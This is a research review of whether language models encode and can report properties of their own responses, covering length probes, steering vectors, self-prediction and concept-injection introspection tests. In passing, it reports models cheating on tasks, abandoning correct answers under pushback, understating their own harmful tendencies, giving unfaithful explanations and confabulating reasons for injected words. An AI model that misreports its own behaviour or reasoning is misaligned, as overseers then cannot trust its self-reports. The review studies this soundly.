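Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, instead used the hidden states of the model that would write the response. They ran Llama-3-8B on 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and trained a small neural network to predict which bin the number of remaining tokens fell into. In 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the number itself for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, also on 1,000 Alpaca prompts. Merzouk and colleagues point out that these predictors were nonlinear and that each study used a single dataset.

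A linear probe is enough to predict response length. In *LEAP*, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) trained one on a single late layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. Across three models and three datasets, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the real lengths. They trained the probe to predict √L instead of the length L, because otherwise a few very long responses dominate the fit. With √L, an error of 50 tokens counts a tenth as much for a 2,000-token response as for a 200-token one.

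In a single run on one server, sorting requests by these predictions cut the average time per output token from 251 milliseconds to 64, compared with 76 milliseconds for the best method that used a separate text encoder.

### Claim 1: a probe can decode length

"Length" can refer to the total number of tokens T, the number already written t, the number remaining r = T − t, or the relative position t/T. T and r are equal at the end of the prompt but differ once the response begins. When a response reaches "So the answer is", the hidden state may indicate that few tokens remain, even if the model never represented the total.

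Merzouk and colleagues predicted r for Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on five datasets of mathematics, reasoning and trivia questions, and on two artificial tasks in which the model counts up or down. They sampled responses at temperature 0.7 and kept only those that ended within 1,024 tokens. This limit excluded about a third of Llama's responses on OpenThoughts, a set of problems that need long reasoning.

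They trained two linear probes, each on the hidden states of all layers together. One predicts T from the last prompt token, and the other predicts r at every position in the response. The simplest baseline always predicts the dataset's median. Another, the countdown, starts from the first probe's prediction of T and subtracts one for each token written. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama.

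| Dataset | Total: median | Total: probe | Remaining: median | Remaining: countdown | Remaining: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 42.3 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 166.3 | 115.3 | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 | 117.2 | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 212.2 | 141.7 | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
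| TriviaQA | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The pre-generation probe beat the median baseline in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. Some of its remaining error is unavoidable because the responses are sampled. When Llama answered each GSM8K question ten more times, a response differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens closes 69% of the gap between the median baseline's error and 34.8. The probe's errors may be slightly too low, because the training procedure adjusted the learning rate according to the error on the evaluation set.

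During the response, the second probe was more accurate than the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations and less accurate by more than one token in five. In those 13, later hidden states added information that the first estimate lacked.

Neither baseline uses position alone, as a countdown from the dataset's median length would. For Llama on GSM8K, the countdown's error would probably be around 60 tokens, because a countdown never corrects its initial error. The probe's error is well below that, at 36.6 tokens, but a control experiment suggests that much of the probe's accuracy comes from tracking progress. When Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the training labels within each response, the probe could learn only that response's average, and its error rose to 67.6, close to the median baseline's 70.2.

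Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the median baseline on another in 19 of 26 cases, but probes trained on the counting tasks never did in 22 attempts. A probe can transfer poorly even when the information is present. Yan and colleagues trained a probe on general chat and tested it on non-English requests, where its rank correlation was 0.50. Updating the probe's weights as responses finished raised this to 0.82 without changing the language model.

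Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether the estimate rises when a model reconsiders. Llama never wrote "Wait" in its GSM8K responses, so they used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times in 1,287 responses. On average, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by 73 at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions. In one example, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

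The probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before a lot of text. Merzouk and colleagues matched the comparison tokens on position and on the size of the probe's error, but could not rule this out. Checking whether larger jumps come before longer continuations would help test this explanation.

### Claim 2: the question's wording does not predict length as well

A probe can't establish this claim when the prompt dictates the length, as in a request for one sentence or for the numbers from 0 to 200, because it may only be detecting the instruction. In the counting tasks, the probe also seems to have been tested on the same prompts it was trained on, since the training and evaluation sets both contain one response for every number from 0 to 300.

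In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write responses of a requested length. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c), where c is the number of words requested and L the number written. They also trained each model to count the words in its own finished responses. Together, the two kinds of training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from the requested length from 31% to 11%, while reinforcement learning alone reduced it to 17%.

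They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of its response. At the first generated token, the correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in early layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last generated token, it was already high at layer 2. LARFT training gave the highest correlations at both positions, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as better planning and better awareness of length.

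The result at the first token has a simpler explanation. All 100 prompts stated a target length, so a probe could predict response length by reading the target, and its predictions would be more accurate for models that follow the target more closely. Suppose the targets are spread evenly from 128 to 512 words, which gives a standard deviation of 111. If the model's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to the targets, the correlation between the target and the actual length is 111/√(111² + 111²), or 0.71. If the errors shrink to a third, the correlation rises to 0.95, with no change in what the hidden state encodes. Predicting how far a response will miss its target would be a better test of planning.

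At the last token, the total length is the number of tokens already written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, found that early layers encode this count. In Llama-2-7B, a small neural network could predict it from the second layer's attention output with an R² of at least 0.95.

When the model determines the length itself, a probe on its hidden state predicts that length better than simple features of the prompt do. For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a linear predictor to the prompt's length and TF-IDF word weights. Its error was 50.5 tokens, compared with 42.3 for the probe and 58.7 for always guessing the median length.

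Yan and colleagues compared their probe with stronger text baselines, three encoders of roughly 110 to 185 million parameters. The probe's rank correlation was 0.08 to 0.17 higher than the best encoder's across the nine settings. Two of the encoders learned from single responses while the probe learned from repeated ones, which may explain part of its lead. But the third encoder, TIE, also learned from repeated responses, and the probe beat it by 0.08 to 0.23.

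These results support the claim for text readers of that size. A larger language model fine-tuned to predict length from the prompt might close the gap.

### Claim 3: the signal is specific to the model

Merzouk et al. and Yan et al. used each model's hidden states to predict only that model's responses, so their results aren't evidence for or against this claim. The closest evidence comes from Milios and Pal, who found that probes on one small model's hidden states were worst at predicting how other models' response lengths differ.

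Models differ in how much they write. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, responses to ShareGPT prompts averaged 555 tokens for Llama3-8B and 1,443 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. An external probe can correct for a constant difference like this without any information about individual prompts. It is harder to predict which prompts a given model will answer at unusual length.

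One way to test this would be to give models A and B the same prompts and train probes to predict log(T_A/T_B), where T_A and T_B are the lengths of their responses. Anything about a question that lengthens both responses by the same proportion cancels out. If A's hidden states predicted the ratio better than those of a third model of similar ability, they would contain accessible information about A's own habits.

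### Claim 4: the model uses the signal

For the steering test, Merzouk and colleagues used the remaining-tokens probe's weights for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B as a vector. They scaled this vector to length 1, multiplied it by α and added it to the hidden state at every position while the model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They used the same questions and random seed for every value of α. The table gives the average response length in tokens, with the share of responses that reached the 1,024-token limit in brackets.

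| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 (0%) | 318 (25.3%) | 111 (0%) |
| −8 | 22 (0%) | 58 (0.2%) | 155 (0%) |
| −4 | 145 (0.6%) | 166 (0%) | 213 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 232 (0.5%) | 230 (0.5%) | 227 (0.5%) |
| +4 | 202 (0.8%) | 798 (67.1%) | 240 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 862 (82.5%) | 1,023 (99.9%) | 283 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 1,024 (100%) | 1,024 (100%) | 741 (58.0%) |

At layer 24, a larger α always gave longer responses. As α rose from −8 to +8, the typical response grew from 65% to 121% of its unsteered length. At layers 8 and 16 the effect was erratic, and at layer 8 a small positive α made responses shorter.

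Merzouk and colleagues used the probability that the unsteered model assigned to each token to measure how natural the text remained. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 84% without steering. With steering at layer 24, it was 73% for α = −8 and 77% for α = +8. It was below 1% at layer 8 with α = −12, so those short responses were probably not sensible answers.

Steering therefore changed how much Llama wrote with limited damage to the text, but Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer and range after seeing the results. They did not measure whether the answers stayed correct, so the shorter responses may have left out necessary steps. They also didn't try random directions, so an arbitrary disturbance might also have changed the length. That is less likely because opposite signs had opposite effects at layer 24.

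The experiment also doesn't test the pre-generation estimate. The vector came from a probe trained on activations taken while the model was responding, and the researchers added it at every position. It could lengthen a response just by making the model less likely to stop at each step.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state just before the reasoning began. On MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual counts was above 0.8 for several models. The researchers then made a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for the easiest problems from the averages for harder ones. Adding this vector lengthened the reasoning, while subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. The length of the final answer did not change.

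They conclude that the models plan how much to reason. But the vector represents the difference between hard and easy problems, so the experiment may only show that a model reasons longer when its hidden states indicate a harder problem. They also report that the vector changes the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, which would affect length even if the model had no estimate of the total length.

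Moon and colleagues changed the length of sentence summaries by scaling the activations in an early layer that best encoded how many tokens the model had written. This worked when they scaled them at every output token but not when they scaled them only at the first, which suggests that intervening only at the start isn't enough. However, they chose these activations because they encoded the count so far, so a signal for total length might behave differently.

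Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that showing that Llama normally uses the signal would require patching it or removing its natural variation. Patching the signal only at the end of the prompt, and not during the response, would test whether the estimate made before the first word has a lasting effect.

### Claim 5: the model can report the length

Models can state a length when asked, but Dong and colleagues found their estimates far less accurate than those from probes. Zhang and colleagues trained models to report the length of finished text, which requires counting but no prediction. This training alone barely changed the models' ability to write to a requested length. On a benchmark scored out of 100, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. Across four models, training on counting and then with reinforcement learning gave scores an average of 3.9 points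 higher than reinforcement learning alone. Training a model to report length therefore seems to help it control length only when it also practises writing to a target.

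## Asking the model to predict its own response

A test of self-report needs a record of what the model does when it responds, to check against its prediction. It also needs an outside predictor for comparison, because the model could predict its response correctly just by guessing from the question.

### Asking in one run and measuring in another

The researcher gives the model a prompt under greedy decoding and records an attribute of the response, such as a length of 240 tokens. In a separate run, without that response in the context, the researcher asks the model what its response to the prompt would be like. The runs are separate because a model that predicted 200 tokens before responding in the same run could then write a response of that length to match its prediction.

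The question should be about a property of the response rather than the response itself, because a model asked to repeat what it would say to a prompt can just answer the prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses questions such as what the second character of the response would be. The model also has to reply without written reasoning. Otherwise it could write out the response and inspect it, which anyone else with access to the model could also do.

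The outside predictor is a second model that gets the same question and the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If it predicts the first model's responses as well as the first model does, the first model's report is not evidence of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access, since people can tell they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Both models also have to do better than always guessing the most common answer.

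### Stated lengths and the probe

Dong and colleagues compared the models' own estimates of response length with their probe's predictions on UltraChat. They told the chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before answering, and gave the base models worked examples with the lengths filled in. They compared each estimate with the length of the model's greedy response from an earlier, separate run.

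The base models' estimates had a rank correlation near zero with the real lengths. Most chat models did only slightly better, and the probe was far more accurate than either group. Dong and colleagues infer that the hidden states encode more about the upcoming response than the models can explicitly access.

However, the probe learned from labelled examples of the model's own response lengths, while the chat models had to estimate with no examples. Tokens are also an unfamiliar unit, since ordinary text doesn't state its token count. But the unit can't fully explain the result, because rank correlation depends only on order. A model that always predicted half the true length would score 1, and one that predicted 500 tokens for the longest tenth of its responses and 100 for the rest would score about 0.52.

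Asking for an estimate may also change the answer. The model was asked to estimate the length of the answer it would write next, but the comparison used its answer from a run without that request. If stating a number makes a model write less, a correct estimate of the shorter answer counts as an error. Recording the length of both answers would show how often this happens.

The base models may have failed for a more basic reason, which is that they are bad at estimating any length, including that of other people's answers. Their failure therefore doesn't establish that they lack awareness of the length of their own responses. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, small text encoders predicted response length well from the prompt alone, so a model that relied only on the wording of the question should score well above zero. Asking the base models to count the tokens in a finished response,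 or to estimate the length of another model's response, would test this explanation.

### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues gave models labelled examples too, which removes the probe's main advantage. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own hypothetical answers, with the correct properties as labels. They drew these questions from six datasets and tested the models on six others, using the same properties, such as whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

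They then trained other models on the same number of examples about the first model's behaviour. The table gives accuracy on the new datasets.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. The earlier formula for comparing probes, which cancels out differences in general ability, gives an average self-advantage of about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap. GPT-3.5 had a self-advantage of only 0.8 points.

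The trained models could also predict how often they would give different answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction would put the probability that the second character is "a" at 70%. On a task like this, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained to predict its own answers, while a model trained to predict another model had an error of 21.3. The training labels came only from greedy answers, so they contained no information about these probabilities.

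In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself during the first round, it should have kept predicting its old answers.

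Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence. They did not give a second model the same further training and ask it to predict the new answers, so some of the change may have been predictable from Claude's answers. GPT-4o was still wrong about its new behaviour nearly two thirds of the time.

### Why short answers are easier to predict

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their answers by simulating them. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract "u" in later ones. It would use the same computation as when it answers normally, so training that changed its answers would tend to change its predictions too.

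Simulation would also explain why the trained models failed on longer responses. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Each word of a review depends on the words before it, and a model that has to reply immediately cannot work through them first.

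Many of the successful predictions are about properties that the first token or two of the answer would reveal. Once a model has computed "Fuji" as its next token, the second character of its answer is fixed. Dong and colleagues' rule that the first token must not reveal the attribute would exclude such cases. The results therefore show that models can report something about their next few characters, but provide little evidence that they can report attributes of a whole response.

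Binder and colleagues' models had training examples and still failed to predict length, which also weakens the objection that Dong and colleagues' models had none. But Binder and colleagues measured accuracy, which could miss a rough sense of length that a rank correlation would detect.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a possible exception in GPT-5.2. They gave the model ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded how often it chose each one after reasoning in writing. In separate runs without reasoning, they asked it either to predict its eventual choice or to choose immediately. Its predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate choices were.

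Asking the model what it would decide after reflection may simply have led it to answer the dilemma more carefully, though the result looks like a forecast of how a long response will end. The researchers could test this by asking other models to predict GPT-5.2's eventual choices. If those predictions were as close as GPT-5.2's own, the forecast would not require access to GPT-5.2's own states.

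### A nearly identical model as the outside predictor

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so neither is an ideal outside predictor for the other. If a model predicts other models' answers partly by computing its own, it will do better on models that resemble it, and best of all on itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included pairs of nearly identical models.

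They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without any further training. Their main material was pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in only a small detail. For each pair, they measured how strongly a model's own probabilities favour sentence S₁ over S₂:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked each model questions such as which of two sentences is better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies. The stated preference is the difference between the log probabilities of the two replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

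If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should correlate better with its own direct preferences than with those of a nearly identical model B. The most similar pairs were versions of the open model OLMo that differed only in their random starting weights.

Song and colleagues used 294 sentence pairs without near-unanimous agreement among the models. A model's stated preferences never correlated with its direct preferences above 0.25. This correlation was not significantly higher than the one between its stated preferences and the direct preferences of a version with different starting weights. More similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The same was true when the models chose between two next words, even in nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, where there was no correct answer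 to lead the models to the same choice.

However, the grammar questions were about English, not about the model. A model could correctly judge a sentence ungrammatical and still give it a higher probability than a grammatical one, for instance because it occurred often in training. Its stated preference would then differ from the preference measured from its probabilities, without any failure of self-knowledge. The models had also not been trained to make this kind of report, and may have needed such training, as Binder and colleagues' models did. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

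Their criticism does apply to an experiment by Naphade and colleagues, in which models that had not been trained for the task predicted, for instance, one of the first ten words of their own reply. Across four kinds of task, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting. If every model named the word it would write, even when asked about another model, each would predict itself best without any special ability to report on its own states.

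The disagreement is partly about what counts as privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models' reports by injecting concepts into their hidden states, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. It attributes this to a model's access to its learned abstractions, but doesn't regard it as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing. A near-identical model would have learned similar abstractions, so it should predict the first model's responses almost as well.

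### Guessing the temperature from the text

A model can also give a correct report about itself by reading what it has just written. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan studied a case in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then used that sentence to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They count this as introspection because the temperature causes the correct report through its effect on the text.

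Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this definition is too broad. They compare the model to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that a researcher used on them while they slept, and correctly says that they have a fever. By their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could predict response length with a small text encoder, so a model that predicted the length of its own response less accurately than the encoder wouldn't meet this standard.

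Researchers repeated the temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They varied the subject of the sentence and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting, so their reports depended mainly on the style of the text.

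In a second experiment, each model judged sentences from all four models, with the original instructions included. Its reports about its own temperature were no more accurate than other models' judgements of the same text, and neither was better than guessing.

Temperature is hard for a model to detect because the sampling program applies it after the network has computed its scores. The model can infer it only from the tokens already chosen. It could still do this better than an outsider, because its own probabilities for those tokens would show how often the program had picked an unlikely one. The four models showed no sign of using this information.

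### Explanations that help predict later answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a self-advantage with a different kind of report, a model's explanation of its own judgement. They asked 18 models to make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. A second model then predicted the first model's judgement about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the first model's diagnosis depended on age, a good explanation should help the second model predict the diagnosis for an older patient.

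The measure, which this report calls gain, is again a share of the possible improvement, here from the accuracy without the explanation to 100%. On 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business, ethics and other areas, the gain was 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the original explanations across five families, and the difference was statistically significant in each. The overall results imply that accuracy without an explanation was roughly 30 points below 100%, so this difference in gain corresponds to about one point of accuracy.

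Some models may have benefited from access to their own written reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also led, by 1.7 points.

The outside models had less information than those in Binder and colleagues' experiments, because they explained their own answers and had no training on the behaviour of the model they replaced. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and each model's reasons will be a better guide to its own next answer. A nearly identical model's explanation might therefore have worked as well as the original, but Mayne and colleagues used only models from other families. The explanations also accompanied an answer, sometimes before it and sometimes after, so the study did not test whether a model can predict a response it has not yet written.

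Despite the average gain, some explanations were seriously wrong. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour can disappear when the outside model also has training data about the target. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one example, a model had misdescribed a programming function, and the task was to predict whether renaming the function's parameters would prevent the error. Each model trained on data about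 itself and on data about the other, and predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Binder and colleagues got a similar result when they asked models whether Llama would change its answer after a user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

### Predicting tendencies rather than single responses

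Researchers could also ask a model how it tends to behave across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with 12 model versions and nine sets of behaviours, including cheating on tasks and giving in to pushback. For pushback, the models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

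| Question | Correlation with the model's actual rates |
|---|---|
| About itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About itself, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| About itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About "capable AI agents in general", given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |

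Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about the model itself. The figure of 0.35 may partly reflect averaging, which cancels out some of the errors in individual answers. A comparison without averaging gave nearly equal results. When a model was given the exact questions, its answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

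Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviours covered in training, but the training also changed those behaviours, so some predictions described the model as it was before training. They suggest that training can connect a report to the model's answer to a single prompt because the model computes that answer when it processes the prompt. No single computation of this kind represents a tendency across many prompts.

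Response length should be easier for a model to learn to report than a general tendency, because a probe can estimate it from a single hidden state. A direct test would be to train a model and a nearly identical copy on the same labelled lengths and compare their predictions for new prompts.

Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviours when the question named them than when it was about AI agents in general. The average difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

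## Checking a model's reports against altered hidden states

Altering a model's hidden state is a more direct test than self-prediction of whether the model's reports depend on that state. If they do, changing the state should change the report even when the visible text stays the same.

Suppose a model estimates that its advice on removing candle wax will take 600 tokens. A researcher replaces the hidden state that encodes response length with one recorded just before the model gave a short answer, and the estimate falls to 50. The question hasn't changed, so the estimate must have depended on that state. If the response also shrinks to about 50 tokens, the same state affects both the estimate and the response. If the model still writes 600 tokens, the estimate is now wrong, and the state it depends on doesn't control the response's length.

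In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted single concepts instead of length signals, a method he calls concept injection. Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes.
3. The dependence runs inside the network, and not through words that the model has already written and can read back.
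4. The model represents the fact that it is in that state before it reports it.

The fourth condition matters when, for example, a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while steering it to say "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", a natural reply to the question, and the steering then supplies "love". The report is accurate and depends on the altered state, but the model needn't have recognized anything about its state before that word. Lindsey did not test this condition directly, but asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, because an impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

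### Asking whether a thought is present

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and saved the hidden state just before the reply. He then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words. He made vectors for 50 words this way.

In the test prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The researcher adds the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, says yes and names the concept. The model must also report noticing the thought before it mentions the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

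Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and other Claude models succeeded less often. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still clearly below 20%. The 20% estimate may be slightly too high, because Lindsey picked the best layer and strength from sets of 50 trials, where the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

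False alarms were more common in some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Base models had so many that each one reported an injection at least as often in trials without one as in trials with one, so their reports were not evidence that they could detect injections.

An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the injections did not increase the number of yes answers. The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought gives it a way to do so. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections when the prompt gave it another way, by inviting it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

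The result depends on the model being told what to look for. When the prompt only asked whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognize the concept in only 2 of 50 replies.

### Noticing an anomaly without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

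*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, with 100 trials each. The model detected 38.2% of injections on average, but it detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept in 47% to 66% of cases, with higher rates for the concepts it detected more often. If a detection counted only when the model also named the right concept, the 38.2% would fall to between 18% and 25%, close to the rate for Claude.

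Gemma was best at detecting concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, but never detected irony or karma. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The concepts one model detects are therefore a poor guide to what another can detect.

A model that names the right concept half the time, out of hundreds of possible ones, can't be guessing. However, if the injection continues during the reply, it also makes the model more likely to say the concept's name, so once the model has said yes, ordinary steering could produce the right name. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a stricter test in Qwen-32B, with steering only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. The injected concept could then affect later tokens only through attention to the stored states from that turn, and the model still showed signs of detecting it.

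A model may also detect an injection internally and then answer no. Lederman and Mahowald found that in the middle layers of the Qwen and Llama models, injections often made the probability of "yes" relative to "no" 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials, but later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* cites an experiment in which removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A greater general tendency to say yes therefore does not explain most of the increase in detection.

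Training can raise detection further. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen2.5-32B model to notice steering. The trained model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But the training may have created a mechanism for this task rather than revealed an existing ability.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also questions what accurate detection consists of. The model might represent its own state as unusual, or it might respond to any irregularity and call it an injected thought because the prompt suggested that description. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their hidden states from a change to their input, which supports the second explanation.

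Another of Lindsey's experiments partly addresses this objection. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it, in separate trials, to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the Claude models did both far more often than chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. But each question specified which kind of information to retrieve, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can notice something odd and tell whether it came from the text or from its own hidden states.

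### Asking whether the model meant to say a word

The experiment closest to the question of unwritten responses tests whether a model keeps a record of what it was about to say:

1. Lindsey asks Claude to read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and immediately name the word it thinks of.
2. He fills in Claude's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread".
3. He asks whether Claude meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.
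4. He repeats the conversation with exactly the same text, but adds the "bread" vector to the hidden states at the sentence. Claude now says more often that it meant to say "bread", and makes up a reason for having thought of it.

Claude could answer the question in step 3 by rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" is a likely reply. It could also compare "bread" with hidden states it computed before the word appeared, which may encode what it was going to say. The injection changes those states but not the text. If Claude used only the text, its answer would stay the same. Its answer does change, which shows that it also uses the earlier states.

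Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs, each a sentence and a word. As a control, he injected a word other than the one in the reply, to check that the effect depended on the match. He also injected the matching word after the reply, while Claude was reading the question about it, and found no similar effect. The timing matters because an intention has to come before the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

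The injection worked best slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1's layers. It had no effect at the layer about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at detecting injected thoughts. The two kinds of report therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, so success at one is weak evidence of a general ability to introspect.

The injected vector might change what Claude takes the sentence to be about, rather than what Claude thinks it intended to say. If Claude's hidden states link the clock to bread, "bread" would seem a sensible reply no matter who gave it. Lindsey measured whether Claude could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still misjudge its topic. Asking Claude, under the same injection, whether "bread" would be a natural reply from somebody else could separate these explanations. If the injection raised acceptance just as much in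 that case, the effect would not be specific to Claude's own intentions.

The vector came from a hidden state when Claude was about to discuss bread, which supports the intention explanation. However, Lindsey added it at the tokens of the sentence, while the model computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt. Attention may carry the vector to that last token, but injecting it only there would more closely test whether Claude uses its prediction of the next word.

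In this experiment, the altered hidden state causes Claude to report falsely that it chose "bread". The method tests whether the report depends on the state, so accuracy has to be measured separately. The intended output is also a single word that the model was about to produce, not an attribute of a longer response.

To test this for length, researchers could prefill a 20-token reply to a question that the model would normally answer in 600 tokens, then ask the model whether it meant to be so brief. If inserting the hidden state from before a short answer makes the model say yes, its report depends on a record of the intended length. Researchers could check that the effect comes from length by inserting hidden states from before short answers on other topics.

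### Finding what a model is ready to say

Concept injection starts from a vector the researcher has chosen. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead searched hidden states for concepts a model could put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

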